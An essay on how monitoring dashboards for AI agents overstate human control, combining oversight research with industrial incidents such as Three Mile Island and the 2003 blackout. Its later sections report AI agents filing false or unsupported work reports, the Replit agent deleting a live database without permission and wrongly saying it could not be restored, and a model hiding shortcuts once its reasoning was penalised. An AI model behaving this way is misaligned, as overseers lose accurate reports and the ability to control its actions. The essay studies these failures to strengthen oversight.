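# Dashboards that overstate human control over autonomous AI systems

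## What a dashboard claims and what oversight requires

A dashboard is a screen that reports the state of a system and usually offers controls over it. Power stations and aircraft have had dashboards for decades, and companies now build them for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions through software tools with limited human involvement. The operator watches the screen and is supposed to step in when an agent goes wrong. A dashboard overstates human control when it leads a reasonable operator to believe that they can see more, that the dashboard covers more, or that they can stop more than is really the case. The danger is that people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls the illusion of human control.

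Suppose a company runs twelve agents that answer customers' emails and issue refunds. Its dashboard lists each agent by name with a green mark and a pause button, and a counter at the top shows zero alerts. Microsoft sells a product of this general type, Agent 365, and *AgentGUI* (2026) presents an open-source one for watching and steering fleets of long-running agents. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) describes a dashboard for managing thousands of agents at once "in a controlled and informed manner".

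An operator draws three claims from such a screen, and each can be wrong while the others are right. The green mark supports a visibility claim about the present state of the system, in this case that the agent is working properly now. The software may have established only that the agent's process answered a signal four minutes ago. The list of names supports a coverage claim about how much of the activity the dashboard includes. Suppose an employee has started two more agents from a laptop and never registered them, so the screen shows twelve of fourteen agents. If the missing two issue most of the refunds, coverage (the share of relevant activity that reaches the monitoring system) is far below twelve fourteenths. The pause button supports a control claim about what the operator can stop, change or undo. Pressing it might halt the agent in mid-task, or it might only keep the agent from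 taking up new work while a queue of refunds goes out.

The zero on the alert counter mixes two of these claims, one about the agents' condition and one about monitoring coverage. An operator reads it as the first, but it is only as reliable as the coverage, and the counter shows the same zero whether monitoring is complete or absent.

### Watching a machine that acts by itself

Engineers called the operator's position "supervisory control" long before there were AI agents. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) defines it as an arrangement in which a person sets the starting conditions, watches, and adjusts from time to time, while a computer closes the control loop. The computer senses what is happening and responds without waiting for the person, as a thermostat does. The name comes from an analogy with the workplace, where a supervisor gives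 general directions and staff work out the details and report back in summary. The person repeatedly plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the result. With an AI agent, instructing means writing a prompt and granting permissions, and intervening may mean only pressing the pause button.

Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, divides the machinery into a computer that deals with the operator and one or more others that do the task. There is typically a gap between them, in the form of delay or limited communication capacity, and everything on the operator's screen and every command must cross it. Sheridan and Hennessy add that the supervisor always sees and acts through the computer and, in a complex system, cannot be aware of everything at once. They thought the system should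 ideally provide all the information a particular decision needs and no more. This advice is sensible but hard to follow because a designer has to choose beforehand what an operator will need in a failure nobody has foreseen.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Bainbridge argued that relying on human operators to supervise automation tends to be self-defeating. Bainbridge was writing mainly about process industries, where designers often regarded the operator as unreliable and automated as much as they could. This leaves the operator with whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, which in practice means monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

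Taking over is hard for someone who has only been watching. Manual skill decays without use, so a formerly expert operator may make the process swing around its target, and then struggle to tell whether the fault or their own clumsy handling is causing the swings. The operator also lacks knowledge of the current situation. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time, and needs more skill than usual because something is already wrong with the plant.

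In Bainbridge's account, monitoring may be the worse job, even though it looks easier. People cannot keep paying effective attention to a screen on which almost nothing happens, so designers add alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms stop working. If a company installed the computer because it weighs more factors, and faster, than a person can, even a perfectly attentive person cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. Bainbridge called monitoring under these conditions an impossible task. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

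*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of case studies, found the old ironies persisting and new ones in cloud computing. It relied on published or reported cases, so it could not establish how common they were. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend the argument from process plants to AI agents. They point out that agents generate intermediate actions and outputs faster than users can meaningfully review them, and that an overseer's presence does not make oversight reliable. An operator who divided an eight-hour shift evenly among a thousand agents would have less than half a minute for each. The paper's claim that using AI erodes overseers' skills is less secure for now, because some of the evidence comes from other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot.

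Much agent work is easier to oversee than Bainbridge's hard cases, which are processes that somebody has to stabilise, such as an aircraft in flight. When a process can be shut down easily and with little disruption, the straightforward answer is to shut it down automatically. Pausing an agent that is drafting a report causes little disruption, but pausing one halfway through moving a live customer database could leave the data in a worse state than letting it finish.

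Some direct evidence also suggests that being able to do a task helps people check an agent's work on it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. On two of the six, the agent delivered defective code that passed the automatic checks. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. Self-described beginners succeeded 17% of the time, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but experience with AI agents showed no association with success. With only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, these figures are rough, but they point in the direction Bainbridge would have expected.

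### From the event to the effect

Suppose one of the refund agents starts paying customers twice. For the operator to prevent the loss, the software must record the payments, and the dashboard must display them in a form that reveals the duplication. The operator must notice it, recognize it as a fault rather than a normal rise in refunds, and act, and the action must take effect before the money has gone. Gaube and colleagues describe much the same sequence, asking whether the right information is available, whether overseers detect it and interpret it correctly, whether they are able to act, and whether an intervention is feasible in the circumstances.

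If these six links are independent, the chance that the whole chain holds is the product of their separate probabilities:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

If each of the six links holds with probability 0.9, a figure chosen purely for illustration, P is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, so the chain fails nearly half the time. Perfecting one link, for example by building a flawless display, raises P only to 0.59. For P to reach 0.9, each link would have to hold more than 98% of the time.

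Real links are not independent, because one cause can weaken several of them. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) observes that time pressure can leave an operator too little time to understand a warning or press the button. A network fault might cut off both the agent's reports and the operator's pause command. What the screen displays also affects how hard people look. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants readily identified faulty code when the checks visibly failed, but missed most of the defects that the checks let through. The comparison is imperfect because a comment beside the failed checks pointed out the problem, and participants could not submit their work until the checks passed. Still, any estimate of the chance of noticing a fault should take into account what the display showed.

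If the six links are not independent, their individual probabilities of 0.9 are not enough to determine the chance that all six hold. That chance could be as high as 0.9, if the links only ever fail together, or as low as 0.4, if no two ever fail at once. Shared causes make links more likely to fail together, which raises the overall chance of success but can concentrate failures in a crisis. Suppose nine events in ten occur in calm conditions, where each link holds with probability 0.95, and one in ten occurs in a crisis, where the probability drops to 0.45. Each link still averages 0.9. If the links are independent within each condition, the overall chance of success is 0.66, higher than the 0.53 that full independence would give, but during the crisis it is below 1%. The company therefore could not use a good average from ordinary days to judge whether the operator would be able to intervene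 in a crisis, when intervention is most needed.

### What the operator must have

Sterz and colleagues take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they hold that an overseer is effective if and only if that person meets four conditions. Causal power means that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing and what each possible intervention would bring about. Self-control means being able to decide on a course of action and follow it through, which someone exhausted or too bored to concentrate may be unable to do. Fitting intentions means that the person wants to reduce the risk.

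A dashboard most directly affects the operator's causal power and epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to let a person influence the system, such as a malfunctioning stop button. An operator with such a button lacks the power it appears to give and also holds a false belief about what to do. They may spend the crucial minute pressing it when revoking the agent's passwords would have worked.

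A stop button can also work as designed without preventing harm. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks might not be effective for agents, some of which take consequential and irreversible actions. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report in *Challenges of Human Oversight* that participants in a 2025 research seminar, considering the remote supervision of driverless cars, asked whether a safe state exists for the vehicle and whether anyone can enforce it unconditionally. The same question applies to the agent halfway through the database, because stopping it helps only if that leaves it in a safe state.

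A dashboard cannot give human overseers self-control or good intentions, though job design may encourage both. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make appropriate intentions more likely.

Sterz and colleagues also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility. An operator whose pause button doesn't work and who has no other way to intervene would therefore not be responsible for what the agent does next, even if their job description puts them in charge. This seems right, and it explains why overstated control is a problem for the operator as well as the public.

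Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how effective oversight must be for a given use. A chain that holds 53% of the time might be good enough for catching typing errors in emails, but few companies would knowingly accept it for payments. Gaube and colleagues set a more concrete standard, judging oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Asking overseers how well they did is a poor substitute for measuring that reduction. In the programming experiment, participants left a silent defect in place in 43 cases, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

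### Overstatement without a lie

A dashboard overstates human control when an operator could reasonably conclude from it that the system provides more control than it does. Ordinary work routinely produces such gaps, even when no one knows the claim is false or intends to mislead the operator.

Some overstatements begin as engineering shortcuts. An engineer who needs a status indicator will use a signal that is easy to obtain, and it is much easier to check that an agent's process is running than that the agent is doing the right thing. In a famous precedent, a lamp at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 showed the command sent to a valve, not the valve's position. Other overstatements come from summarising. Sheridan and Hennessy accepted that operators who cannot cope with all the details need a summary, and suggested offering a more direct view alongside it. But a designer who reduces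 hundreds of actions to one colour has to decide how many can fail before green becomes amber, and the operator may never learn the threshold. Bainbridge warned that a display ideal for normal conditions can hide abnormal ones as they develop.

Marketing stretches claims further, because readers easily mistake a description of what a product is for with what it does. Research papers can invite the same mistake. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* describes managing thousands of agents in a controlled way by consolidating information about them. Consolidation helps with display, but control depends on the rest of the chain. *AgentGUI* is more guarded. It acknowledges that its user study was small and rather homogeneous, and it leaves experiments with live human steering to future work. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on agents, Zhu and Cai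 (2026) sensibly treat a product's availability as evidence that somebody deployed an interface, but not as evidence that the interface is reliable.

A claim can also start out true and become overstated when the system changes. Engineers may give an agent a new tool whose actions bypass the log, and the alert counter will stay at zero. Or they may have written the pause button when each agent ran as a single process. If agents can later start helper agents, the button will stop only the original process, and the helpers will keep issuing refunds.

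## When a display shows a command, old data or the agent's own report

A mark on a dashboard is the last of several steps. Something changes in a machine or a database, a sensor or a query detects the change, a network carries the result, and software stores it, summarises it and displays it as a lamp, a number or a colour. When one of the refund agents pays a customer, for instance, the payment processor records the transaction, the dashboard's software fetches the processor's records every minute, and a counter goes up by one. The counter is good evidence about refunds, though it can be up to a minute out of date.

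Designers can also take the number from an easier source. The counter might go up when the agent requests a refund, whether or not the processor pays it. It might keep showing the last total it received after the connection fails. Or it might repeat the agent's own message that it has issued forty refunds. On most days these counters would all match the processor's records, so the operator has little chance to find out which kind is on the screen before something breaks and the numbers diverge.

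### The valve light at Three Mile Island

Three Mile Island is a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Its second reactor was a pressurized water reactor, in which pumps push water through the core under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer regulates that pressure. A relief valve on top of the tank opens if the pressure gets too high and closes when it drops. If the relief valve sticks open, operators can shut a block valve on the same line.

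At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island stopped. Rosztoczy (2019), in *Root causes of the Three Mile Island accident*, traces this to operators who were trying to clean a water-purifying unit. The steam generators could no longer carry enough heat away, so pressure in the reactor system rose and the relief valve opened, as designed. The reactor shut down automatically, the pressure fell, and the control system signalled the valve to close. All this took less than fifteen seconds. The valve stuck open, but its light on the control panel went out, so the operators thought it had closed.

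The plant added the light after the relief valve stuck open a year before the accident, according to the President's Commission on the accident, which reported later in 1979. But the light showed only whether the control system had sent the signal to close, so a valve that had received the signal and jammed open looked the same as a closed one. By Rosztoczy's count, relief valves had by then failed to close seven times at plants from the same designer, Babcock & Wilcox.

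Water and steam now escaped through the open valve. Pressure kept falling, and after about two minutes emergency pumps automatically began to inject more water. But the operators were watching the water level in the pressurizer, which was rising. Their training had taught them to judge the amount of water in the whole system by that level and to avoid filling the pressurizer completely, so they cut the injection back. The gauge correctly showed the level in the pressurizer, but the operators needed to know the level in the reactor, for which they had no gauge. When the leak is at the top of the pressurizer, steam can collect in the reactor and uncover the core while the pressurizer level stays high. Rosztoczy explains that nobody had analysed this kind of leak, so the operators' training and simulator exercises left it out.

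Several other instruments gave signs of an open valve. The valve's discharge pipe reached about 285°F, and one of the plant's emergency procedures treated 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. The operators told the President's Commission that the pipe usually ran hot because a valve had been leaking into it. The shift supervisor also knew that the relief valve had opened briefly and expected the pipe to take some time to cool. About eleven minutes into the accident, an alarm signalled a high water level in the sump of the containment building, where the escaping coolant was collecting. The gauges for the discharge tank were behind the main control panel, out of the operators' sight. Rosztoczy also lists rising temperature and pressure in the containment building, high neutron readings and vibrating coolant pumps as signs. More than a hundred alarms went off early in the accident, and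 the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones.

Many of these signs had a harmless explanation, and the light gave the operators a reason to prefer it. The pipe would be hot, for example, if the valve leaked a little and had just opened and closed. If the operators had known that the light looked the same whether the valve was closed or stuck open, the pipe temperature would have been among their best evidence of the valve's position.

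Staff shut the block valve about two hours and twenty minutes after the accident began, as the next shift was arriving. This stopped the leak, but steam in the system now prevented water from circulating naturally through the core. About half the core melted, although little radiation escaped.

The President's Commission concluded that inappropriate action by the operators was the main factor that turned a minor incident into a serious accident. It also held that poor training, unclear procedures, the design of the control room and a failure to learn from earlier incidents contributed to the operators' actions. A separate inquiry for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, put more emphasis on management. Rosztoczy thinks both inquiries neglected the design process, and that the designer made the basic mistakes of not classifying the relief and block valves as safety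 equipment and never analysing what a stuck relief valve would do.

This is persuasive about prevention, since tests under accident conditions would probably have exposed the relief valve's weakness. But the light still mattered. The block valve worked, so once the relief valve had stuck, the operators' main problem was not knowing that they needed to use the block valve.

### Measuring the valve itself

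The NRC required changes to procedures before it required changes to instruments. Seventeen days after the accident, its *Bulletin 79-06A* (1979) told owners of Westinghouse pressurized water reactors to instruct operators not to make decisions from a single indication when others could confirm it. Each plant also had to list the signs of an open relief valve, such as the temperature of the discharge pipe. If the valve was still open after pressure had fallen below its closing point, operators were to shut the block valve by hand.

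That helps, but a busy operator still has to infer a valve's position from indirect evidence. The regulator's action plan after the accident therefore included item II.D.3, which called for position indication for relief and safety valves in the control room, according to the NRC's *Task IID Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements*. The item applied to plants with operating licences and to applicants for them. Under NUREG-0737, which clarified the requirement in 1980, plants could use either a reliable valve-position detector or a reliable indication of flow in the discharge pipe. The corresponding rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), title 10, section 50.34(f)(2)(xi), requires direct indication in the control room of whether these valves are open or closed. Applicants for approval of a standard plant design must still show that they comply with the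 technically relevant Three Mile Island requirements, according to the text that FindLaw reproduces.

One way to meet the requirement is to listen for steam rushing through the valve. *Acoustic monitoring of relief valve position* describes tests of sensors on six common types of relief and safety valve. Depending on the type, the sound level was a hundred to a thousand times greater with the valve open than with it shut, so background noise is unlikely to confuse the reading. Sensing the flow also has an advantage over sensing the position of the valve's moving parts, because the operator ultimately wants to know whether coolant is escaping.

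Direct indication can still fail, either because the sensor breaks or because nobody sees the result. NUREG-0737 allowed a simpler, single-channel indicator only where operators had backup ways to determine the valve's position and emergency procedures explaining them. At Three Mile Island, two panel lights correctly showed that valves on both emergency feedwater lines had been left shut. A maintenance tag covered one light, and an operator missed the other for about eight minutes.

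A sensor can also measure the right thing over too small a range. In March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a distillation tower about 170 feet tall, and they pumped liquid in for roughly three hours while almost none flowed out. The US Chemical Safety Board reported in 2007 that the level transmitter covered only about the bottom nine feet. Once liquid rose past that range, the reading depended on the liquid's density rather than its depth, and it drifted down as the contents warmed. Shortly before the tower overflowed, the screen showed about eight feet and falling when the true level was about 158 feet. A reading of "above nine feet, depth unknown" would have been less precise but much more useful. A separate high-level alarm did not sound, the sight glass was too dirty to read, and the control system displayed the flows in and out on different screens, which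 made it harder to see that the tower was filling. The explosion and fire killed fifteen people and injured about 180.

### An alarm system that went quiet

A display that was accurate when it appeared can also become false if it doesn't update. On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario. In its 2004 final report, the US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force traced the start of the blackout to northern Ohio and the utility FirstEnergy. Shortly after 2:14 that afternoon, the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stalled while processing an event. New data accumulated until they overflowed the memory set aside for them. The software issued no further alarms and gave the operators no notice that it had stopped.

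Power grid operators cannot constantly monitor every measurement from every line, so they rely on alarms to direct their attention. FirstEnergy's operators heard none and acted as if the grid's condition had not changed. The server that ran the alarm software failed at 2:41. A backup took over with the alarm program still stalled, and it failed thirteen minutes later. Some screens then took up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three. The computer staff received automatic pages about the servers and had the main one running again by 3:08. The alarms still did not work, but the staff did not ask the control room about them.

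Three high-voltage lines failed at 3:05, 3:32 and 3:41, each after touching overgrown trees. People outside the control room telephoned with signs of trouble, including staff at a neighbouring utility who had seen one of the lines trip and reconnect at 2:27. FirstEnergy's operators gave these calls less weight than their own screens, which showed no alarms. They didn't begin to realise until about 3:45 that the alarm system had failed and the grid was in danger. They also lacked the large wall map of the network that many other control rooms used, which might have made the failed lines obvious. At 4:06 another major line failed and the collapse began to spread uncontrollably. The task force estimated that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before then could have prevented the wider blackout.

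Besides the alarm failure, the task force blamed FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own system, its failure to trim trees, and weak support from the organisations that coordinate the grid across a region. One of these, the Midwest Independent System Operator, should have been able to notice what FirstEnergy had missed. It used a state estimator, a program that combines measurements into a consistent estimate of the network's condition. Around midday, an analyst had switched off the program's automatic runs to fix a problem and forgotten to switch them back on. The coordinator was also monitoring some critical parts of the network with outdated data, so it was a poor backup for FirstEnergy.

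### Time stamps and heartbeats

A dashboard can show a measurement's age by subtracting its time stamp from the current time, so that the operator sees "agent responding, 4 minutes ago" beside the green mark. The time stamp has to give the time of the measurement, because a screen that stamps each number when it redraws the page can make an hour-old figure look new. The clocks also have to agree, and they often don't. The task force's investigators had to reconcile records from the blackout whose time stamps were wrong because computers had fallen behind or clocks did not match the national standard.

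Readings need to be more recent when damage can build up faster. If the refund agents together pay thirty customers a minute, they can send 120 refunds in the four minutes since the last check. A company willing to risk at most fifteen wrong refunds would need a reading no more than thirty seconds old, and even newer to give the operator time to react. Once a reading passes its age limit, the software should replace the green mark with "unknown". If the mark stays green and the time appears in small type, the operator has to work out the reading's age for every agent, all day.

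Time stamps work less well for messages that arrive only when something happens. An agent that answers emails may send nothing for an hour because no one has written or because it has crashed. To distinguish the two, a component can send a heartbeat, a short message at regular intervals even when it has nothing to report, so that a missing heartbeat serves as a warning. The task force pointed out that an alarm system can raise an alarm when it fails, and that FirstEnergy's lacked this function.

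Suppose each agent sends a heartbeat every ten seconds and the dashboard declares it lost after three misses in a row. Ignoring network delays, a crash then shows up within thirty seconds. If the network loses one message in a hundred at random, three in a row will go missing one time in a million. But an agent sends 8,640 heartbeats a day, so a fleet of a thousand would produce about nine false alarms daily. Waiting for a fourth miss would reduce this to about one every twelve days and add ten seconds to the delay. Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, so false alarms would be more common than this.

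A heartbeat shows only that the component sending it is running. FirstEnergy's restarted server could have sent regular heartbeats from 3:08 on while the alarm program on it did nothing. A better check is to feed a harmless test event, such as a dummy line failure or a dummy refund, into the system where real events enter and confirm that the alarm reaches the operator's screen.

### What agents write about their own work

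An AI agent may take hundreds of steps in an hour. The plan, progress notes and final summary it writes are much easier to read than the log of those steps, which makes them attractive to show on a dashboard. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) observes that a coding agent's report becomes the main account of what has changed, and that developers and other agents use it to decide what to do next. It calls an agent's false or unsupported claims about its own actions and results "unfaithful reporting". In one example, an agent reported that it had fixed the code that sets up a database, but the new routine discarded every instruction meant for the database.

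The study began with cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then conceded that it was inaccurate or unsupported. This is a good way to learn what forms false reports take, but not how common they are, because it leaves out every false report that nobody challenged. The concession is also a self-report, and a chatbot may concede merely because the user pressed the point.

A "done" message is of little use if it appears whatever happened. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), researchers gave an agent tasks in the kind of software that companies use to manage stock and orders. The agent almost always reported success, whether its solution was optimal, mediocre or wrong. In one case it invented a rule that damaged LED boards had to go in a fridge, and wrote working code based on it. The researchers suggest that the feedback agents receive explains this. The software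 returns an error at once for a misspelt field name, but accepts a valid instruction that breaks company policy. The researchers found the mistakes only by running a separate check on the outcome.

Some invented figures show how little such a message is worth. Suppose an agent gets 70% of its tasks right, and reports success on 99% of those and on 97% of the ones it gets wrong. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a task is right, given a report of success, is

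0.70 × 0.99 / (0.70 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0.97) ≈ 0.704

The agent's own report raises the chance that the work is correct by less than half a percentage point. If an independent check passes 95% of correct work and 20% of faulty work, a pass raises that chance to about 92%. A dashboard may show the same tick in both cases.

### The plan as a stand-in for the work

Some experienced users treat an agent's plan as evidence of what it did. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee agents. Most never made a point of looking at an agent's reasoning while it worked, and the interviewees spoke most about reviewing the results afterwards. During that review, five relied heavily on the plan as a faithful account of how the agent had worked. One of them looked at the plan and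 said of the agent, "I don't care what it does in between." Another developer compared the agent's changes with its own explanations and concluded that "it did the right thing based on what it said". That comparison tests whether the changes match the agent's account, but not whether the work is correct.

Mitchell and colleagues cite this finding as an example of developers treating the plan as a proxy for what an agent will do. In the interviews, developers also used the plan afterwards instead of checking what the agent had done, which appears riskier. The sample is small, and twelve of the 17 participants worked for the same company as the researchers, so the figure of five in 17 can't be generalized to all developers. One participant did read and approve every line. The developers also tended to give agents small tasks, for which glancing at the plan may be a sensible way to save effort.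 Dhanorkar and colleagues regard such shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than people can read. That is fair, but the plan is still not a record of what the agent did.

Agents do depart from their plans. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of a programming agent across four language models and eight variations of the plan it was told to follow. The standard plan helped the agent solve more problems, and periodic reminders of the plan reduced violations and improved results. A poor plan led to worse results than no plan. The researchers supplied these plans, whereas the developers in the interviews often drafted theirs with the agent, which might improve compliance or might only make the developers more confident of it. Either way, a dashboard that ticks off the steps of an approved plan needs some evidence for each tick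 other than the agent's own report.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted the live database of a customer, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses. Lemkin was trying out the agent and posting about it on X. By his account, he had told it to make no further changes without permission. On about the ninth day of the trial, it nonetheless ran commands that wiped the database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

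Lemkin's posts describe several kinds of false report. Before the deletion, he had complained that the agent was covering up faults with invented data and misreporting test results. Afterwards, in screenshots he published, the agent admitted that it had acted without permission and attributed this to panic. A language model generated that explanation when asked to account for itself, so it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. The agent also said the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried the restore function and it worked.

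Here the agent's report understated the operator's control. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have given up on data he could recover in minutes. A false report of disaster can lead an operator to the wrong action, although people who worry about agents' self-reports usually have false reassurance in mind.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that the agent had deleted production data and called this unacceptable. He said the company was starting to automatically separate the databases that agents use for development from those that serve customers. He also said users could restore a project from backups with one click, and promised a mode in which the agent could discuss and plan without changing anything. These measures do not rely on the agent to describe its work accurately. However, most of the detail about the agent's messages comes from one customer's posts, and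 one case is not enough to establish how often such reports are false.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many AI models write out their reasoning as they work, and a dashboard can display that text or have another program scan it for signs of trouble. The text can reveal more than a final summary, but it can change depending on what the developer rewards or penalizes in training. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026, Google describes a training run in which a model's written reasoning was accidentally subjected to a penalty for taking shortcuts. Google reports that shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but that this did not mean the model took fewer shortcuts. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

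An operator whose dashboard counted admissions would have seen a large improvement, even though the reasoning had become a worse guide to the model's behaviour. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. To count the unmentioned shortcuts, the company must have had some way of identifying them other than the model's own admission. A customer who sees only the reasoning has no other way to identify them. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent could also conceal bad behaviour deliberately if it could predict what its overseer was unlikely to inspect.

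Written reasoning is still useful to operators. The shortcuts that the model did discuss were visible because somebody could read its reasoning. Reasoning can also reveal what an agent is about to do while there is still time to prevent it, and why it chose one action over another, which a log of completed actions may not show. If an agent writes that it is about to skip a test or delete a table, the operator has a good reason to look immediately. The absence of such a warning is much weaker evidence that all is well, for the same reason that a silent alarm system was weak evidence in Ohio.

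The natural fix is to compare the agent's report with a record the agent did not write. Mitchell and colleagues propose checking agents' summaries against raw logs of their actions. But a log entry showing that the agent called the refund function records only a command, the same weakness as the light at Three Mile Island. The payment processor's ledger shows whether money moved. A careful dashboard would therefore display "agent reports 40 refunds" and "processor confirms 43 refunds, 20 seconds ago" separately and highlight the difference. The agent should not be able to edit the ledger, or the two figures might match only because the agent changed it.

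An agent's report is easy to check against another system's records when it concerns payments, files or database entries. Checking is harder when the agent produces a legal summary or a market analysis. The dashboard can confirm that the document exists and when the agent finished it, but no database query can establish that a summary is fair to its sources, so someone still has to read it.

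## What a dashboard leaves out

Comparing an agent's report with the payment processor's ledger works only for agents the dashboard includes. If the company doesn't know an agent exists, nobody will think to check its report.

Coverage is the amount of activity that reaches the monitoring system divided by the amount that should reach it. The software can count the activity it receives but not the activity it never receives, so the total has to come from another source. If a dashboard bases the total on its own list of agents, it can show 100% coverage no matter how many agents are missing from the list.

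The refund company's dashboard lists twelve of the company's fourteen agents, and it could truthfully show that 100% of registered agents are reporting. If the two missing agents issue 600 of the day's 1,000 refunds, the dashboard covers only 40% of refunds. It covers an even smaller share of the money refunded if those two handle the larger claims. Someone trying to prevent losses needs to know that share, which a list of agents doesn't show.

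The processor's ledger records every refund, whichever agent issued it, so anyone who compares its 1,000 refunds with the dashboard's 400 will see that the dashboard is incomplete. Much of what agents do has no such ledger. An agent that reads confidential files and sends emails from an employee's account leaves traces in several systems, none of which has a complete record of what it did.

### Seven years of missing orders

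Banks that trade on futures exchanges use surveillance software to scan orders for signs of market abuse, such as spoofing, in which a trader misleads others about demand by placing orders they intend to cancel. In June 2021, while connecting a new exchange, staff at J.P. Morgan Securities discovered that their software had not been receiving all the data from exchanges where the firm already traded.

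*In the Matter of J.P. Morgan Securities LLC* (2024), an order by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets, reports that the firm failed to surveil more than 99% of order messages on one US exchange from 2014 to 2021, which amounted to billions of messages. Surveillance gaps of varying size affected at least 30 trading venues around the world. The firm admitted these facts and told the regulator that it had closed all the gaps by 2023.

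The immediate cause was that the bank had not set up certain data feeds to bring in complete data. It checked quarterly whether some of its surveillance data were complete, but it exempted feeds that came directly from exchanges because it assumed that data from a "golden source" needed no testing. An exchange's own records can be excellent even when the bank hasn't received all of them.

The CFTC does not describe what the surveillance staff saw on their screens in those years. They probably saw very little from the worst-affected exchange, because software that receives almost no orders raises almost no alerts. They would have seen much the same if every trader there had behaved perfectly.

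In September 2020, nine months before the discovery, the firm settled earlier spoofing charges and, as part of the settlement, told the regulator that its systems now monitored trades on more than 40 futures and options exchanges. The firm says it did not know about the gaps at the time. It is unclear whether the worst-affected exchange was among them, but the number of exchanges is a poor measure of coverage because an exchange is counted whether the software receives all of its orders or fewer than 1% of them.

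The missing orders were also far from a random sample. According to the firm, most of those on the worst-affected exchange came from three large algorithmic trading firms with "sponsored access", which lets clients trade through a member's connection to the exchange. A spot check of the bank's other clients could have found no orders missing.

The penalties totaled about $448 million. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, imposed $250 million in *In the Matter of JPMorgan Chase Bank, N.A.*, and the Federal Reserve (2024) added about $98 million. The CFTC (2024) set a $200 million penalty but counted $100 million of the bank's payments to the other two regulators toward it. It is less clear how much harm the gaps did. In a February 2024 filing that Banking Dive quotes, the bank said a nearly complete review of the missed data had found no employee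 misconduct and no harm to clients or the market. This is the bank's own assessment, though a gap in surveillance is not evidence of misconduct.

The CFTC ordered the firm to finish its review and report any related misconduct. It also required an independent consultant to assess, among other things, the firm's controls for keeping an accurate and complete inventory of every venue where it trades. This assessment directly addresses the denominator. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Released From OCC Order Over Trading Surveillance Gaps* (2026) reported that the OCC ended its companion enforcement order in March 2026 without giving a reason.

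### What a day without alerts is worth

How much a silent dashboard should reassure an operator depends on its coverage. Suppose a monitoring system receives 70% of activity and detects 80% of the faults in what it receives. If faults are spread evenly across the activity, it detects 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, of all faults. If there is a 5% chance of a fault on any given day and the system never raises a false alarm, a day without alerts lowers the probability that a fault occurred that day from 5% to about 2.3%.

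A day without alerts can then come about in two ways. Either there was no fault, which has a probability of 0.95, or there was one and the system missed it, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.44 = 0.022. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a fault given a silent day is

0.022 / (0.022 + 0.95) ≈ 2.3%

With complete coverage, the system would miss only 20% of faults, and the same calculation gives

0.010 / (0.010 + 0.95) ≈ 1.0%

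An operator who wrongly believes that coverage is complete will therefore underestimate the remaining risk by more than half. With no coverage, the chance stays at 5%. On J.P. Morgan's worst-affected exchange, where coverage was below 1%, a day without alerts would have lowered a 5% chance to no less than 4.96%.

If false alarms are equally likely on days with and without a fault, they make silent days rarer but leave these percentages unchanged.

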